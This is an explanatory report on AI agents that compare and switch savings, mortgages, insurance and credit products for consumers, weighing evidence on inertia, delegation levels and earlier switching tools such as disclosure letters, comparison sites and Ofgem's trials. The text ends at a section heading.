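# AI agents that choose and switch financial products for consumers: gains in competition and risks to consumers

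## What are these agents, and what can they do today?

AI agents for consumer finance are software systems that compare savings accounts, loans, cards and insurance for a person and, in some cases, carry out the change. An agent answers questions as a chatbot does, but it also takes actions for its user, such as filling in an application or moving money. The provider is the bank, lender or insurer that sells the financial product. The agent supplier is the company that builds or runs the agent, and it may also be a provider, since a bank can put an agent in its own app. The best-known agents reached the market during 2026, mostly in the United States.

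Suppose a saver has £10,000 in an account that pays 1% interest, while other banks pay 4%. Moving the money would earn her another £300 a year before tax, but she has left it where it is for years. This is partly because of search cost, the time and effort of finding and understanding the alternatives, and partly because of switching cost, the time, money and risk of moving. The result is what economists call inertia, staying with a product although a better one is available and worth the move. Now she asks an agent to find a better account and move the money. In *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?*, a post on the British blog Monevator, The Investor (2026) imagines doing this with one muttered instruction to round up loose cash and put it somewhere lucrative. In practice the task has at least eight steps, and software is much better at some of them than at others.

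### The steps of a delegated switch

The agent first reads the balance, rate and withdrawal conditions of the customer's current product. In the US this mostly works. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the help page for its assistant's money features, describes a link through Plaid, a company that passes account data from more than 12,000 financial institutions to apps that customers choose. Some institutions share a balance but no percentage rates or due dates, so the user may have to type in the rate on her old account. OpenAI offers the link only in the US, so a British saver would have to describe her account or upload a statement.

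The agent then has to learn what the customer needs, such as whether she will want the money by spring or would accept a fixed term. Mills (2026) calls this "goal data" in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review he led for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. He warns that an agent without good goal data will competently pursue the wrong objective, and that people do not always state their goals. Current assistants address this by remembering what users tell them. For example, if a user says she wants to keep a certain sum in her current account, ChatGPT can save that and use it in later conversations about money.

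A general assistant can also look up rates on the web, compare accounts and explain the trade-offs. The available product data limits these comparisons. Mills notes that providers describe their products in their own terms and formats, and that no universal machine-readable catalogue exists. The agent therefore covers only part of the market, depending on which sites it can read and which firms have arrangements with its supplier.

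Applying for the new account is harder. Muse, the personal agent that Meta announced in September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026), can open a browser and fill in forms. But a bank also has to verify a new customer's identity, and suppliers tend to leave that step to the human. For instance, when a ChatGPT user connects her credit report, the credit bureau Experian runs its own identity form, and OpenAI tells her to enter personal details and verification codes there, not in the chat. The six building blocks that Mills says this kind of finance requires include identity and a formal way for a person to delegate authority to an agent.

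Most current products stop before moving the £10,000. Engineers designed payment systems for transactions that a human starts. Muse can pay at an online checkout, after asking the user, with a one-time card number from Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. This is different from sending savings from one bank to another, which the finance features of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude cannot do.

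Dealing with the old account matters less for savings than for a current account, where salary payments and direct debits have to be moved to the new one. ChatGPT's finance features can neither open nor close an account. Monitoring, the last step, is easier. Account data refreshes automatically once the user has connected it, and Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and notifies them when something changes. Users need this monitoring because a good rate today may be an introductory bonus that ends in a year.

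### How much the user hands over

An agent can run this errand with very little power or with a lot. The level of delegation is how much the user hands over, and the clearest definitions come from a survey of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts, which the research firm Yonder ran for the FCA in April 2026. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* describes three levels and gives a version of each for switching financial products:

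- At level 1, the AI looks at the person's income, spending, borrowing and existing products and suggests options that may suit her better. She decides, and she takes any action herself.
- At level 2, the AI can also fill in the forms and complete the switch, but only if she gives permission for that switch.
- At level 3, she sets conditions in advance, such as lower fees or a better rate. The AI decides when a switch is worth making, moves her direct debits, and tells her afterwards.

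Mills divides the same range more finely, into five roles for the human. His labels describe the person's role, not the AI's, so a "consultant" is a human whom the AI consults while it leads the work. The two scales correspond roughly as follows:

| Level in the survey | Human's role in Mills | Mills's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI recommends | Operator | AI summarises product terms or explains account features |
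| 1. AI recommends | Collaborator | AI compares savings products while the user refines the request |
| 1. AI recommends | Consultant | AI builds a switching plan and asks for preferences |
| 2. AI acts with permission each time | Approver | AI prepares an application or transfer for approval |
| 3. AI acts alone within set limits | Observer | AI executes approved actions and logs them for review |

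The two scales match only loosely in the bottom row. In Mills's example of the observer role, the AI carries out actions that someone has already approved, whereas at level 3 in the survey the AI decides whether to switch at all. Respondents were therefore saying whether they would use an AI with more discretion than the one in Mills's example. Mills does not expect every use to reach the end of his scale, and thinks few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous.

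### Who supplies the agents

Mills also sorts agents by who controls the screen or voice that the customer deals with, and arrives at five kinds of supplier.

Banks can add an agent to their own apps. They already have the customer's data and a fair amount of her trust, but little incentive to send her £10,000 to a rival. Comparison sites, which Mills groups with other third-party aggregators, already cover many providers and can add an agent to their service. General assistants already have a large audience. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and similar topics.

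Phone operating systems could become a fourth route, through their built-in assistants. Mills thinks this route could grow quickly because it is so close to people's everyday habits, and points to how fast Apple Pay and Google Pay spread.

The remaining kind is an agent that the customer picks or builds herself. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) describes such agents as popular with developers but not yet widely used. According to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw. A customer can also build a simpler tool with Replit, a service that writes software from plain-language requests. Plaid offers a connector for Replit, so she can ask for a finance app that runs on her own account data. Mills expects more individuals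 to create their own agents and hand them some of their financial management. He also thinks this model depends most heavily on infrastructure that is not yet in place.

These categories overlap. The insurer Aviva and the comparison site MoneySuperMarket have put apps inside ChatGPT, and Mills counts the bank NatWest among the firms that have integrated with an AI interface. Google supplies both a general assistant and a phone operating system. A saver may see a single conversation when a general assistant is relaying a comparison site's results.

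### What is on sale in late 2026

Most personal finance features from the large AI companies can only read account data and give advice. ChatGPT's finance features launched in May 2026 as a preview for Pro subscribers and are now also available to US users on the free plan. Once users connect their accounts, ChatGPT can show spending by category, find subscriptions, track net worth and discuss questions such as whether to move idle cash into a higher-yield account. OpenAI says the features cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, change account settings, or open or close accounts.

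Anthropic followed on 5 November with a product that draws its answers from the accounts a user connects (*Introducing Personal Finance in Claude*, 2026). It is in beta for paying subscribers in the US. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that it analyses up to two years of transactions over a read-only connection, so Claude can see the data but cannot move or invest the money. Keverenge adds that Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet. Some banks offer similar connections themselves. Grasshopper Bank in the US invites its customers to connect Claude or ChatGPT to live account data, also through a read-only connection (*Your Bank. Your AI. Your Insights*).

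For the saver with £10,000, all of these are level 1. She can use them to find out that she is earning too little interest and to consider where to move her money, but she has to make the decision and the switch herself.

Muse, which Meta launched in the US on 8 September 2026, does more. It is free for most uses, with paid plans for heavier use. It runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, where it has its own browser, and users message it through an app or WhatsApp. Meta says Muse can negotiate for the user, and its examples of tasks include booking travel, selling a car for a higher price and lowering a bill. A second program, called the Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and it keeps a record of what it has done and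 plans to do. This puts Muse at level 2 in the survey's terms, at least for shopping and correspondence.

*Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026) lists the financial data that users can share with Muse, including balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information. Muse can also use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. It therefore has many of the abilities needed to switch a savings account, since it can view the old account, use a browser, fill in forms, log in and ask for permission. However, Meta's examples don't include opening a savings account, and a bank may block the agent, as JPMorgan Chase already does with outside agents that log in using customers' credentials.

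The agents with the most freedom over money are at brokers. Mills reports that Robinhood and Public, two US investment platforms, let customers connect their own agents to carry out trading strategies using criteria the customer has set. Robinhood also lets a customer's agent spend on a credit card. That comes close to level 3. In Germany, Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August on tighter terms. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that users there had to approve each trade and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

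Trading probably came first because an agent can do it inside one account, at one firm that has chosen to let it in. Switching involves two firms, one of which is about to lose the customer, with an identity check in between.

Some add-ons let AI assistants act as well as advise. ChatGPT supports third-party plugins that can place trades, with their own connections and confirmations, and OpenAI keeps these separate from its finance features. Era, a company with a finance connector in Claude's directory, advertises that users can turn financial goals into automated actions. ChatGPT's own finance features don't yet submit applications for financial products, but OpenAI wants ChatGPT to handle this step. Its launch post describes a user who gets a credit card recommendation, sees her odds of approval and submits the application, all inside ChatGPT, with the software company Intuit as a partner.

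### How many people want this

Yonder asked respondents how likely they would be to use each level if it were available now. Across all the kinds of task, 36% would definitely or probably use an AI that recommends, 30% one that acts with permission each time, and 20% one that acts alone within set limits. For switching products, the figures were 39%, 31% and 21%. The FCA equates the 20% with 11 million UK adults. Only 4% of respondents would definitely use the autonomous version and 16% probably would, while 41% would definitely not. Among people aged 25 to 34, 30% would use the autonomous version, compared with 7% of those over 75.

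Actual use is lower and involves much less autonomy. Of the 92% of respondents who do any personal-finance task, such as budgeting or paying bills, 16% use AI to help. Most of these users have it summarise or explain things (72%) or suggest what to do (61%). Only 14% of them, or roughly 2% of everyone who does any personal-finance task, give an AI continuing access to their data, accounts or software. Among people who used AI while shopping for a savings account, three-quarters compared its advice with other sources, and 22% followed its suggestion.

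Other estimates of use are much higher. Digital Watch's *Millions turn to AI to manage finances across the UK* cites a Lloyds Banking Group figure of more than 28 million UK adults using AI for budgeting and saving over a year, compared with Mills's figure of about 9 million for financial questions. The FCA's survey is probably more useful here because it separates asking a chatbot a question from giving it access to an account.

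The figures on willingness warrant more caution than the figures on use. Respondents judged a short description of a product that had no price, no named supplier and no record of mistakes. They also saw the three levels in rising order, which may have made the last one seem more extreme than it would have alone. The answers are also not quite consistent, since 20% said they would use an AI that acts by itself on their finances, but only 13% said they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, which such an agent would normally need.

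## Why do so few people switch, and what does it cost them?

How much an agent is worth depends on what its user loses by staying put. For a savings account, switching pays when:

(new rate − old rate) × balance × time > search cost + switching cost

The left side is the extra interest, and the right side is the effort and expense of getting it. For the saver with £10,000, moving from 1% to 4% earns an extra £300 in a year. Suppose she spends two hours finding the new account and one hour opening it, and values her time at £15 an hour. Her time is worth £45, so the move leaves her £255 better off. If she had only £500 in the account, the same move would earn her £15 and leave her £30 worse off.

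So with £500 she is right to stay, rather than held back by inertia. On these assumptions, she breaks even at £1,500 if the rate gap lasts a year and at £500 if it lasts three. Small balances are common in the UK. The FCA's *More people have bank accounts* reports that one in ten people have no cash savings and another 21% have less than £1,000 to draw on in an emergency. At a gap of three percentage points, none of them could gain more than £30 a year by switching.

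An agent lowers the cost of switching. If she only had to spend ten minutes checking and approving the move, her time would cost £2.50 and she would break even with about £83 in the account. Any fee for the agent adds to this cost. If the agent charged £5 a month and she used it for nothing else, she would need more than £2,000 in the account to come out ahead.

The rule is hard to apply because a saver has to search before she knows how much she would gain. If she assumes that all banks pay about the same, she has no reason to look, and so she never finds out that she is wrong.

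### Savings

Mills cites an FCA estimate that about £300 billion of British savings is in low-interest accounts. He doesn't give the method or the cut-off for "low", and the total depends heavily on the cut-off. In an update on the cash savings market, the FCA (2024) counted £252 billion in accounts that paid no interest in June 2024. Professional Paraplanner's *UK adult savings balances earning 1.5% interest or less exceeds £300 billion* (2026) reports £338 billion in accounts paying up to 1.5%, based on the savings app Spring's analysis of market data. The savings platform Flagstone counted £1.3 trillion earning less than half of Bank Rate, the Bank of England's main interest rate, which was then 4.5% (FF News' *£1.3 Trillion of UK Savers' Cash*). Spring and Flagstone both want savers to move their money, so they have some interest in reporting a large total.

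Spring's figure is the most useful for estimating the loss because Spring also gives the average interest rate, 1.03%. If all £338 billion earned 4% instead, savers would receive about £10 billion more a year. This is an upper estimate, since banks might not keep paying 4% if every saver asked for it. The average account in Spring's analysis held £6,593, which would earn about £196 more a year at 4%. But £284 billion of the total was in accounts holding more than £10,000, where the extra interest would easily justify an hour or two of effort.

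Consumers also lose interest on money held in current accounts. *Savings disaster as Britons lose £10BILLION to low-interest accounts* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports another Spring analysis, which found about 6.5 million current accounts that paid no interest and held over £10,000 throughout 2025. Spring estimated that this money would have earned nearly £10 billion in interest at a savings rate of 4.11%. Some of the balances were presumably set aside for a tax bill or a house purchase, so not all of the money was idle.

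Savers with instant-access accounts can often earn much more by switching, even without locking their money away. The FCA found that easy-access accounts paid 2.11% on average in June 2024, while 174 instant-access accounts on sale that August paid more than 4%. People often compare existing instant-access deposits with new fixed-term ones, which paid an average of 1.66% and 4.52% respectively at British banks in October 2026, according to Financial News' *Average new mortgage rate rises to 4.70% in October* (2026). That comparison overstates the penalty for inertia, because part of the higher rate is payment for locking the money away.

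The gap looks even wider in the United States. The newsletter essay *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium* puts the best online savings rates above 4%, roughly ten times the national average.

Some of the British gap is a loyalty penalty, the difference between what a provider gives long-standing customers and comparable new ones. Banks often close an account to new customers and keep the existing ones in it. The FCA found that typical rates at the nine largest providers were lower on closed easy-access accounts than on those still on sale. A saver who does nothing can also fall behind when rates change. MoneyAge's *Savings balances earning 1% or less surge in 2025* reports that the number of accounts paying 1% or less rose from 1.6 million to 22 million in 2025, as providers cut their rates.

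### Mortgages

A careful measurement of inertia comes from American mortgages. Most US home loans have a rate fixed for 30 years, but when market rates fall, the borrower can refinance by paying off the old loan with a new, cheaper one. *Failure to Refinance* (Keys, Pope and Pope, 2014) examined about a million fixed-rate loans that were active in December 2010. These borrowers were paying 5.52% on average, when a new loan cost about 4.3%.

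Some borrowers paying more than 4.3% had good reason not to refinance. The researchers assumed that refinancing cost $2,000 plus 1% of the loan, which a borrower who is about to sell may never recover. It can also make sense to wait, since someone who refinances today would have to pay those costs again to refinance if rates fell further. Keys and his co-authors used a formula from the economists Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson that weighs the interest saved against the costs and the value of waiting, with a 10% chance of moving house each year. For reasonable inputs, refinancing is worthwhile under the formula only once rates have dropped by one to two percentage points. By this measure, 41.2% of the borrowers should have refinanced, far fewer than the 91.4% who, by simple arithmetic, would have saved money over the life of the loan.

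Many of these people could not have got a new loan, because house prices had collapsed and lenders had become strict. The researchers therefore excluded borrowers with weaker credit scores, any late payment, or home loans above 90% of the property's value. Of the 376,000 households left, about 20% would have gained from refinancing and apparently could have done so, but had not. The median household in this group would have saved $160 a month, worth about $11,500 in total after accounting for costs, tax, discounting and the chance of moving. The researchers estimated the missed savings across the US at about $5.4 billion. By December 2012 the interest rate on new loans was only 3.35%, yet 40% of the group were still in the same house with the same mortgage.

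Keys and colleagues could not see these borrowers' current incomes or credit scores, so they could not tell whether lenders would have turned some of them away. They checked by comparing counties. The share missing out was 20.2% where unemployment was highest and 19% where it was lowest, so job losses probably explain little of it.

In July 2011, a non-profit lender in Chicago wrote to 446 of its borrowers, whom it had already found eligible, and offered them a 4.7% loan with no upfront costs. Of these borrowers, 84% did not respond. The median household that did not respond gave up $17,700 in interest savings over the life of the loan.

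As the researchers acknowledge, much of this money was a transfer from households to the investors who owned their loans. The effects may still go beyond the household. *Refinancing, Monetary Policy, and the Credit Cycle* (Amromin, Bhutta and Keys, 2020) reviews the later research and describes how obstacles to refinancing weaken monetary policy, because a rate cut does less for people who keep their old loans.

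In late 2026, by contrast, the average British borrower would lose by switching mortgages early. Financial News gives the average rate in October as 4.04% on existing mortgages and 4.70% on new ones. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Projects Uneven UK Mortgage Costs as Rate Decision Nears* (2026) reports that nearly 750,000 households had rates below 3% on deals due to end during the year, and faced an average rise of £170 a month. With rates that low, they were right to keep their deals for as long as they could. The expensive mistake is to do nothing once a fixed deal has ended, because the loan then normally moves to the lender's standard variable rate, which is usually much higher.

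### Insurance and credit cards

The loyalty penalty in insurance grew out of annual renewal, which let insurers raise the price a little each year for customers who did not check. In its 2020 study of home and motor insurance, the UK regulator estimated that 6 million policyholders had paid high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average for their risk. Since January 2022, its rules have barred insurers from charging a renewing home or motor customer more than an equivalent new customer. Prices still differ between insurers, so customers can save money by comparing them at renewal.

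Credit cards have the highest rates of these products. The average rate on balances that incur interest was 21.48% in October 2026, according to Financial News, while the average for a new personal loan was 10.08%. Someone who owes £3,000 on a card for a year pays about £644 in interest, compared with about £302 on a loan at the average rate. The national cost of not switching is harder to estimate for cards than for savings, because a lender may refuse the borrower or charge her more than the average, whereas any bank will take a deposit.

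### How many people switch

Few sources count switches directly. The April 2026 survey behind Mills comes closest to covering every market, but its question combined shopping around for a product, taking one out and switching, so the middle column overstates switching. The column also includes respondents who don't have the product, which matters most for mortgages.

| Product | Shopped around, took out or switched in the past year | What usually prompts a choice |
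|---|---|---|
| Vehicle insurance | 37% | Annual renewal |
| Savings accounts | 32% | Nothing, unless a fixed term or bonus ends |
| Home insurance | 31% | Annual renewal |
| Current accounts | 19% | Nothing |
| Credit cards | 19% | Nothing, unless an introductory rate ends |
| Mortgages and other property finance | 6% | End of a fixed deal |
| Other credit or loans | 3% | A need to borrow |

ClearScore's *Is your old savings account paying less than a new one?* cites a June 2026 survey of 1,096 members of Which?, the British consumer organisation, in which 29% had not switched savings accounts since 2021. People who join a consumer organisation probably pay more attention to rates than most, so the share in the whole population is likely higher.

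Roughly a quarter of borrowers whose fixed-rate mortgage deals end appear to move to a different lender. EconoTimes cites a forecast by the trade body UK Finance that 1.8 million fixed-rate deals will end in 2026, or about 150,000 a month. Lenders approved 36,800 remortgages in October, and Credit Connect's *Mortgage lending increased in November* (2026) explains that this count includes only borrowers who change lender. The estimate is approximate because deals don't end evenly through the year and some approved loans never go ahead.

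### Why people stay

Some people don't know what their savings earn. In a survey for Flagstone, 48% of people with a savings account could not give its interest rate, according to FF News. The FCA had found much the same in a study that used 2013 data, according to Miller in *FCA to overhaul £700bn savings market*. An agent with access to the account can easily tell people their rate, provided that the bank shares it.

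Others know about a better deal but misjudge it or forget about it. After a third round of letters in Chicago, in 2013, Keys and colleagues helped to survey 32 households that had not taken up the offer. Up to a quarter had never opened the letter. Of those who had, just over a third meant to call the lender but had not got round to it, and another third thought the savings were too small. Households that ignored this round were passing up $94 a month on average. The sample is tiny and includes only people who answered the phone, but the results fit what the FCA saw in Britain, where some savings accounts required customers to renew a bonus every year and most did not. Software is good at arithmetic and at remembering dates.

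Paperwork puts off a further group. ClearScore cites a September 2025 survey in which 16% of savers called switching too much hassle, and 9% said they probably should move but "can't be bothered". In the Chicago offer, the lender had done the screening and the borrower only had to phone a loan officer to get started, yet most never did, which suggests that even a little hassle can put people off. An agent at level 1, which recommends and leaves the rest to the user, is much like that letter. If the Chicago result carries over, much of the benefit would come only at level 2 or 3, where the agent also does the work.

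Some people also avoid switching because they fear that something will go wrong, such as a missed bill or money lost between two banks. An agent could reduce this fear by tracking every payment, but it also raises new ones. In the survey for Mills, more people expected AI to increase their risk from scams than to reduce it at all three levels of delegation, and the gap was widest for the autonomous version.

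Agents can do much less about exit charges. Suppose the saver's £10,000 is in a fixed-term account at 3% with six months to run, and leaving early costs 90 days' interest. Moving to 4% would earn her an extra £50 over the six months but cost her £74, so she should wait. An agent can work this out and check again when the term ends, but it can't remove the charge.

An agent also cannot make a lender accept a borrower. In the American mortgage data, the share of borrowers who seemed to be making a mistake by not refinancing fell from 41.2% to about 20% after excluding those who probably could not qualify. Some of that fall may be because people with good credit are also quicker to refinance. Even so, counting everyone on a bad rate would have greatly overstated inertia. An agent could at least save the user a pointless application by checking eligibility first.

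Finally, some customers stay because they like their bank. They may use its branch or trust its staff to sort out problems. If that is worth more than £300 a year to the saver, she loses nothing by staying at 1%, and an agent that moved her money would make her worse off. But banks can also use this preference as an excuse for low rates. The FCA accepts that branches and service are part of a savings account's value, but it expects a bank with unusually low rates to show that customers use and value them. Many of the assessments it reviewed from the nine largest providers gave no clear reason why a low-paying account was still fair value.

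### Does low switching mean weak competition?

A low switching rate is weak evidence that competition has failed, though politicians and regulators often read it that way. If every bank paid 4% on savings, nobody would have a reason to move, and almost nobody would switch even though the market was working very well.

Switching rates also exclude customers who get a better deal from their existing provider. A British borrower whose fixed deal ends can take a new one from the same lender, and remortgage figures don't include her. A saver can ask her bank to match a rival's rate, or move to a better account at the same bank. If she has £10,000 and a ten-minute call raises her rate from 1% to 3.5%, she gains £250 a year. Moving to a rival that pays 4% would add only another £50, which may not be worth an afternoon of her time. An agent could help by finding the rival's rate and asking her bank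 to match it.

A high rate of shopping around also proves little. Vehicle insurance has the highest rate in the table, yet it is one of the two markets where the regulator considered the loyalty penalty bad enough to ban. Active customers don't protect passive ones if the provider can tell them apart and charge them different prices.

Price differences are therefore better evidence than switching rates, and in savings they point to weak competition for customers who don't switch. The largest banks generally pay less than the market average on standard easy-access accounts, and even less on accounts they have closed to new customers. They were also slow to pass on higher rates. The FCA found that nine of the biggest providers passed on 28% of the rise in the base rate to easy-access savers between January 2022 and May 2023, but 51% to savers with fixed-term and notice accounts (cited in Yurday,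 2026, *Are savings rates keeping pace with Bank Rate?*).

The same pattern appeared in 2026. Yurday reports that the average quoted rate on a two-year fixed cash ISA, a tax-free savings account, rose from 3.72% to 4.6% between December 2025 and October 2026, while the average instant-access rate fell from 2.20% to 2.08%. Competition can't explain the whole difference, because fixed rates partly follow expectations of future Bank Rate. But fixed-term savers have to choose again when their term ends, so a bank that wants to keep their money has to offer a decent rate then, whereas it faces no such deadline with a saver who has left £10,000 in an old account at 1%.

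## Did earlier comparison and switching tools lower what people pay?

Consumers had help with switching long before AI agents. Banks and regulators have written to them about better deals, websites have compared prices, and some companies have made the whole switch for them. These tools did different amounts of the customer's work, and researchers have measured the results of several, so they are a useful guide to what an agent might achieve.

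### Telling savers about better rates

The simplest kind of help is to tell people they could earn more. Adams, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure*, tried this in 2015 with more than 124,000 customers of five British savings providers. The average customer was 54 and had held the account for nine years. The average balance was £15,740, partly because the researchers deliberately included many people with large balances. Moving to the best rate on the market would have earned the average customer another £123 in the first year. At four of the five providers, customers could also get a better rate by switching to another account with the same provider, which took about 15 minutes.

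In each trial, the researchers picked customers at random to receive extra help and compared them with a control group. Across the five trials, the extra help raised the share who switched from 8.7% to 9.5%. If every extra switcher gained £123, the average gain would be less than £1 per customer contacted. The 9.5% probably overstates switching, because the researchers counted anyone who emptied the account, including people who spent the money.

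The layout of the letter made some difference. Switching rose from 2.6% to 4.5% when better rates appeared on the front page of an annual statement, but there was no measurable effect when they appeared on the back of a letter about a coming rate cut. Showing customers only the best rate at their own provider raised switching by 2.9 percentage points, but adding competitors' rates reduced the effect to 1.8 points.

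Many customers had not read the letters. In phone surveys of 761 people from these two trials, about 40% could not remember receiving anything. Most of those who did remember had only skimmed it or stopped at the first page. More than half of respondents did not know that their own provider offered a higher rate on an equivalent account, which was the letters' main message.

Well-timed reminders increased switching somewhat. At one provider, where customers were nearing the end of a one-year introductory rate, 40% of the control group switched. An email reminder raised that share by 5.3 percentage points and a text message by 4.2. Emails worked best in the two weeks before the rate fell.

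The largest effect came from a pre-filled switching form. One provider wrote to long-standing customers about better rates, and half of them also received the tear-off form with a prepaid envelope. Signing and posting it would move the customer to an otherwise identical account with a higher rate. Of those who got the letter alone, 3% switched, compared with 12% of those who also got the form. Both groups had the same information about rates, so this is good evidence that paperwork itself stops people from switching.

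Still, 88% of the customers who received the form did not switch, although they only needed to sign it. The form moved customers only to the provider's own best rate, which in these trials was between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points lower than competitors' rates. An agent that searched the whole market could find the higher rate, but a customer might be less willing to approve a move to an unfamiliar bank.

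### Comparing prices online

The savers in those trials had not been looking for a new account. Comparison websites, which mostly serve people who are already shopping, have a better record.

Brown and Goolsbee (2000), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, studied American term life insurance, which pays out if the customer dies within a fixed period. From about 1996, websites let shoppers enter their age, sex, medical details and the cover they wanted, and returned dozens of quotes in seconds. Shoppers still had to buy the policy offline and might need a blood test to qualify.

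The researchers had records of almost 11,000 term policies sold between 1992 and 1997, but these did not show which buyers had gone online. They therefore used a separate survey of nearly 100,000 people to estimate internet use among similar people, such as those of the same age in the same state. Then they tested whether prices fell faster in groups that took up the internet faster. In simplified form, their equation was:

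log(price per $1,000 of cover) = b × share of the group online + buyer and policy characteristics + year

They set the online share to zero before 1996, when few of the sites existed. The other terms account for factors such as age, smoking, policy size and interest rates, so b measures the price difference associated with internet use. When they grouped people by age and state, b was about −0.5, which means a group with 10 percentage points more people online paid roughly 5% less. They estimated that the growth of the internet cut term life prices by 8% to 15%. The published version, *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (Brown and Goolsbee, 2002), gives the same range.

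Whole life insurance, which the comparison sites did not cover, helps test whether term life prices fell for other reasons. If people living longer were the cause, whole life insurance should have become cheaper too. Prices for the two products followed almost the same path until 1995, when both were about 7% lower than in 1992. Over the next two years, term prices dropped sharply while whole life prices stayed level or rose slightly. Rising internet use before 1996 had no significant effect on term prices. These results are strong evidence that the comparison sites caused much of the fall in term prices.

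The researchers estimated that buyers of new policies gained $115 million to $215 million a year. They could not tell which company had sold each policy, so they could not rule out that some buyers paid less because they chose a worse insurer.

Within groups of similar people, the spread of prices also grew until about 5% of the group had researched insurance online, and then it shrank. This fits the economic theory of search, which says that most sellers can charge a lot when hardly anyone compares prices. Once a few people compare, some sellers cut prices to attract them while others keep charging everyone else the old price. As more people compare, the high prices become harder to sustain.

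The study covers people who were buying a new policy and had to choose one anyway, so it provides little evidence about people who would never visit a comparison site, such as most of the savers who ignored their letters.

### Making the move easier

Comparison sites leave the customer to carry out the switch. In Britain, the Current Account Switch Service has done most of that work for bank accounts since 2013. The customer applies to a new bank and agrees a date. Over seven working days, the new bank gets the list of direct debits and standing orders from the old bank, sets them up again and takes over the balance. The old bank closes the account, and the service then redirects payments still sent to it. If something goes wrong, the service's guarantee entitles the customer to a refund of any resulting interest and charges.

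The process is reliable. According to the Current Account Switch Service's (2026) dashboard for April to June, the service has completed 99.3% of switches within seven working days, and 92% of users were satisfied. It has carried out 12.9 million switches since launch, about a million a year.

That pace has gone up and down without much lasting growth. The Current Account Switch Service's *Switching data*, updated in July 2024, gives 1.4 million switches over 12 months, but there were only 1.05 million in 2025. The total recovered to more than 1.2 million in the year to June 2026 (*Current Account Switch Service reports 39% year-on-year rise in H1 switching*, 2026). The number of switches in the next three months was 42% higher than in the previous quarter (*Current Account Switch Service records highest quarter of switching since 2023*). Still, 1.2 million switches a year is only about one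 for every 45 British adults. This figure leaves out people who open a second account and keep the first, so it understates how many try a new bank.

The low figure seems to have more to do with how little many customers would gain by switching than with ignorance or bad experiences, since 75% of people have heard of the service and nearly all its users are satisfied. Most British current accounts have no monthly fee and pay little or no interest, so someone who never uses an overdraft may get nothing from moving except a one-off cash bonus. The service also starts only after the customer has picked a bank. It removes most of the effort of switching, but it doesn't prompt anyone to consider switching or help them find a better account.

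The service opened to everyone at once, so there is no control group to show how many of its users would have switched without it. The totals also don't show how much better off users were afterwards.

### Choosing the deal as well

Ofgem (2019), Britain's energy regulator, tested a service that also did the searching for customers. Its five randomised trials in 2018 and 2019 involved households that had spent at least three years on a default tariff, the rate that customers pay if they have not chosen a deal, which is usually more expensive. Suppliers bid to offer these households an exclusive one-year tariff. The current suppliers passed each household's tariff and energy use data to Energyhelpline, a price comparison service, which calculated what the household would save.

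Each household then received three letters over several weeks. The first announced the offer, the second gave the personal saving and the third was a reminder with a deadline. To switch, people could phone Energyhelpline or go online, and they needed to give only their name and postcode. They could also choose a different tariff. The table shows how many households switched, including those that chose another deal:

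| Trial | Switched after the letters | Switched in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| First, letters from the household's own supplier | 26.9% | 2.6% |
| First, letters from Ofgem | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Second | 24% | 3.5% |
| Third | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Exclusive tariff from a less well-known supplier | 19% | 4% |
| New offer to households that ignored the first trial | 14% | 2% |

These effects are far larger than those of the savings letters. Switchers saved about £300 on average in the first trial, according to Ofgem's *Eight times as many people get a better deal*, and £263 in the third, according to Ofgem's *Record numbers of people save money*. In the third trial, the switching rate was 25 percentage points higher than in the control group. At £263 per switch, that averages about £66 for every household that received the letters.

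In the second and third trials, Ofgem sent some households similar letters without the exclusive tariff. Of these households, 17.5% switched in the second trial and 24.5% in the third, so the tariff added about five or six percentage points. Most of the effect on switching came from the rest of the package, which included a personal savings figure, a deadline, reminders and someone to handle the switch.

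People were still selective about deals, however. About 70% of switchers in the second and third trials took the exclusive tariff, but only 26% did when it came from a less well-known supplier. In all five trials, most of those who switched through Energyhelpline did so by phone, and interviewees told Ofgem they found it reassuring to have someone explain the tariff. Almost a quarter of Energyhelpline's switchers in the first trial were over 75, the age group least interested in autonomous AI in the FCA's survey. An agent without a phone line might therefore miss some of the people these trials reached.

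The second trial also showed a risk of relying on someone else's data. The supplier sent Energyhelpline incorrect consumption figures for most customers with one type of meter, so their letters showed the wrong savings. Ofgem had to exclude 19,276 people from the analysis.

A one-year tariff saves money for only a year, so the household has to switch again to keep saving. Ofgem's *Prompting sustained engagement in energy tariff switching* (2020) followed about 49,000 households from the first trial for another 17 months. In that time, 63% of those that had switched after getting the letters switched again, compared with 33% of those that had not switched during the trial who now did so.

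People don't seem to have learned to shop around from their first switch. The few control-group households that had switched on their own were no more likely to switch again than anyone else. Most of the difference in repeat switching came from Energyhelpline, a comparison service that began reminding its customers eight weeks before their tariffs ended. Of those who had used it, 69% switched again, compared with 38% of those who had gone directly to another supplier. Some of this gap may reflect the kind of person who uses a comparison service, but most repeat switches happened around the time of the reminders.

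The follow-up also makes the original results slightly less impressive. A third of the control group switched during those 17 months without any special letters, so some of the switches the trial prompted would have happened later anyway.

### Leaving it to an automatic service

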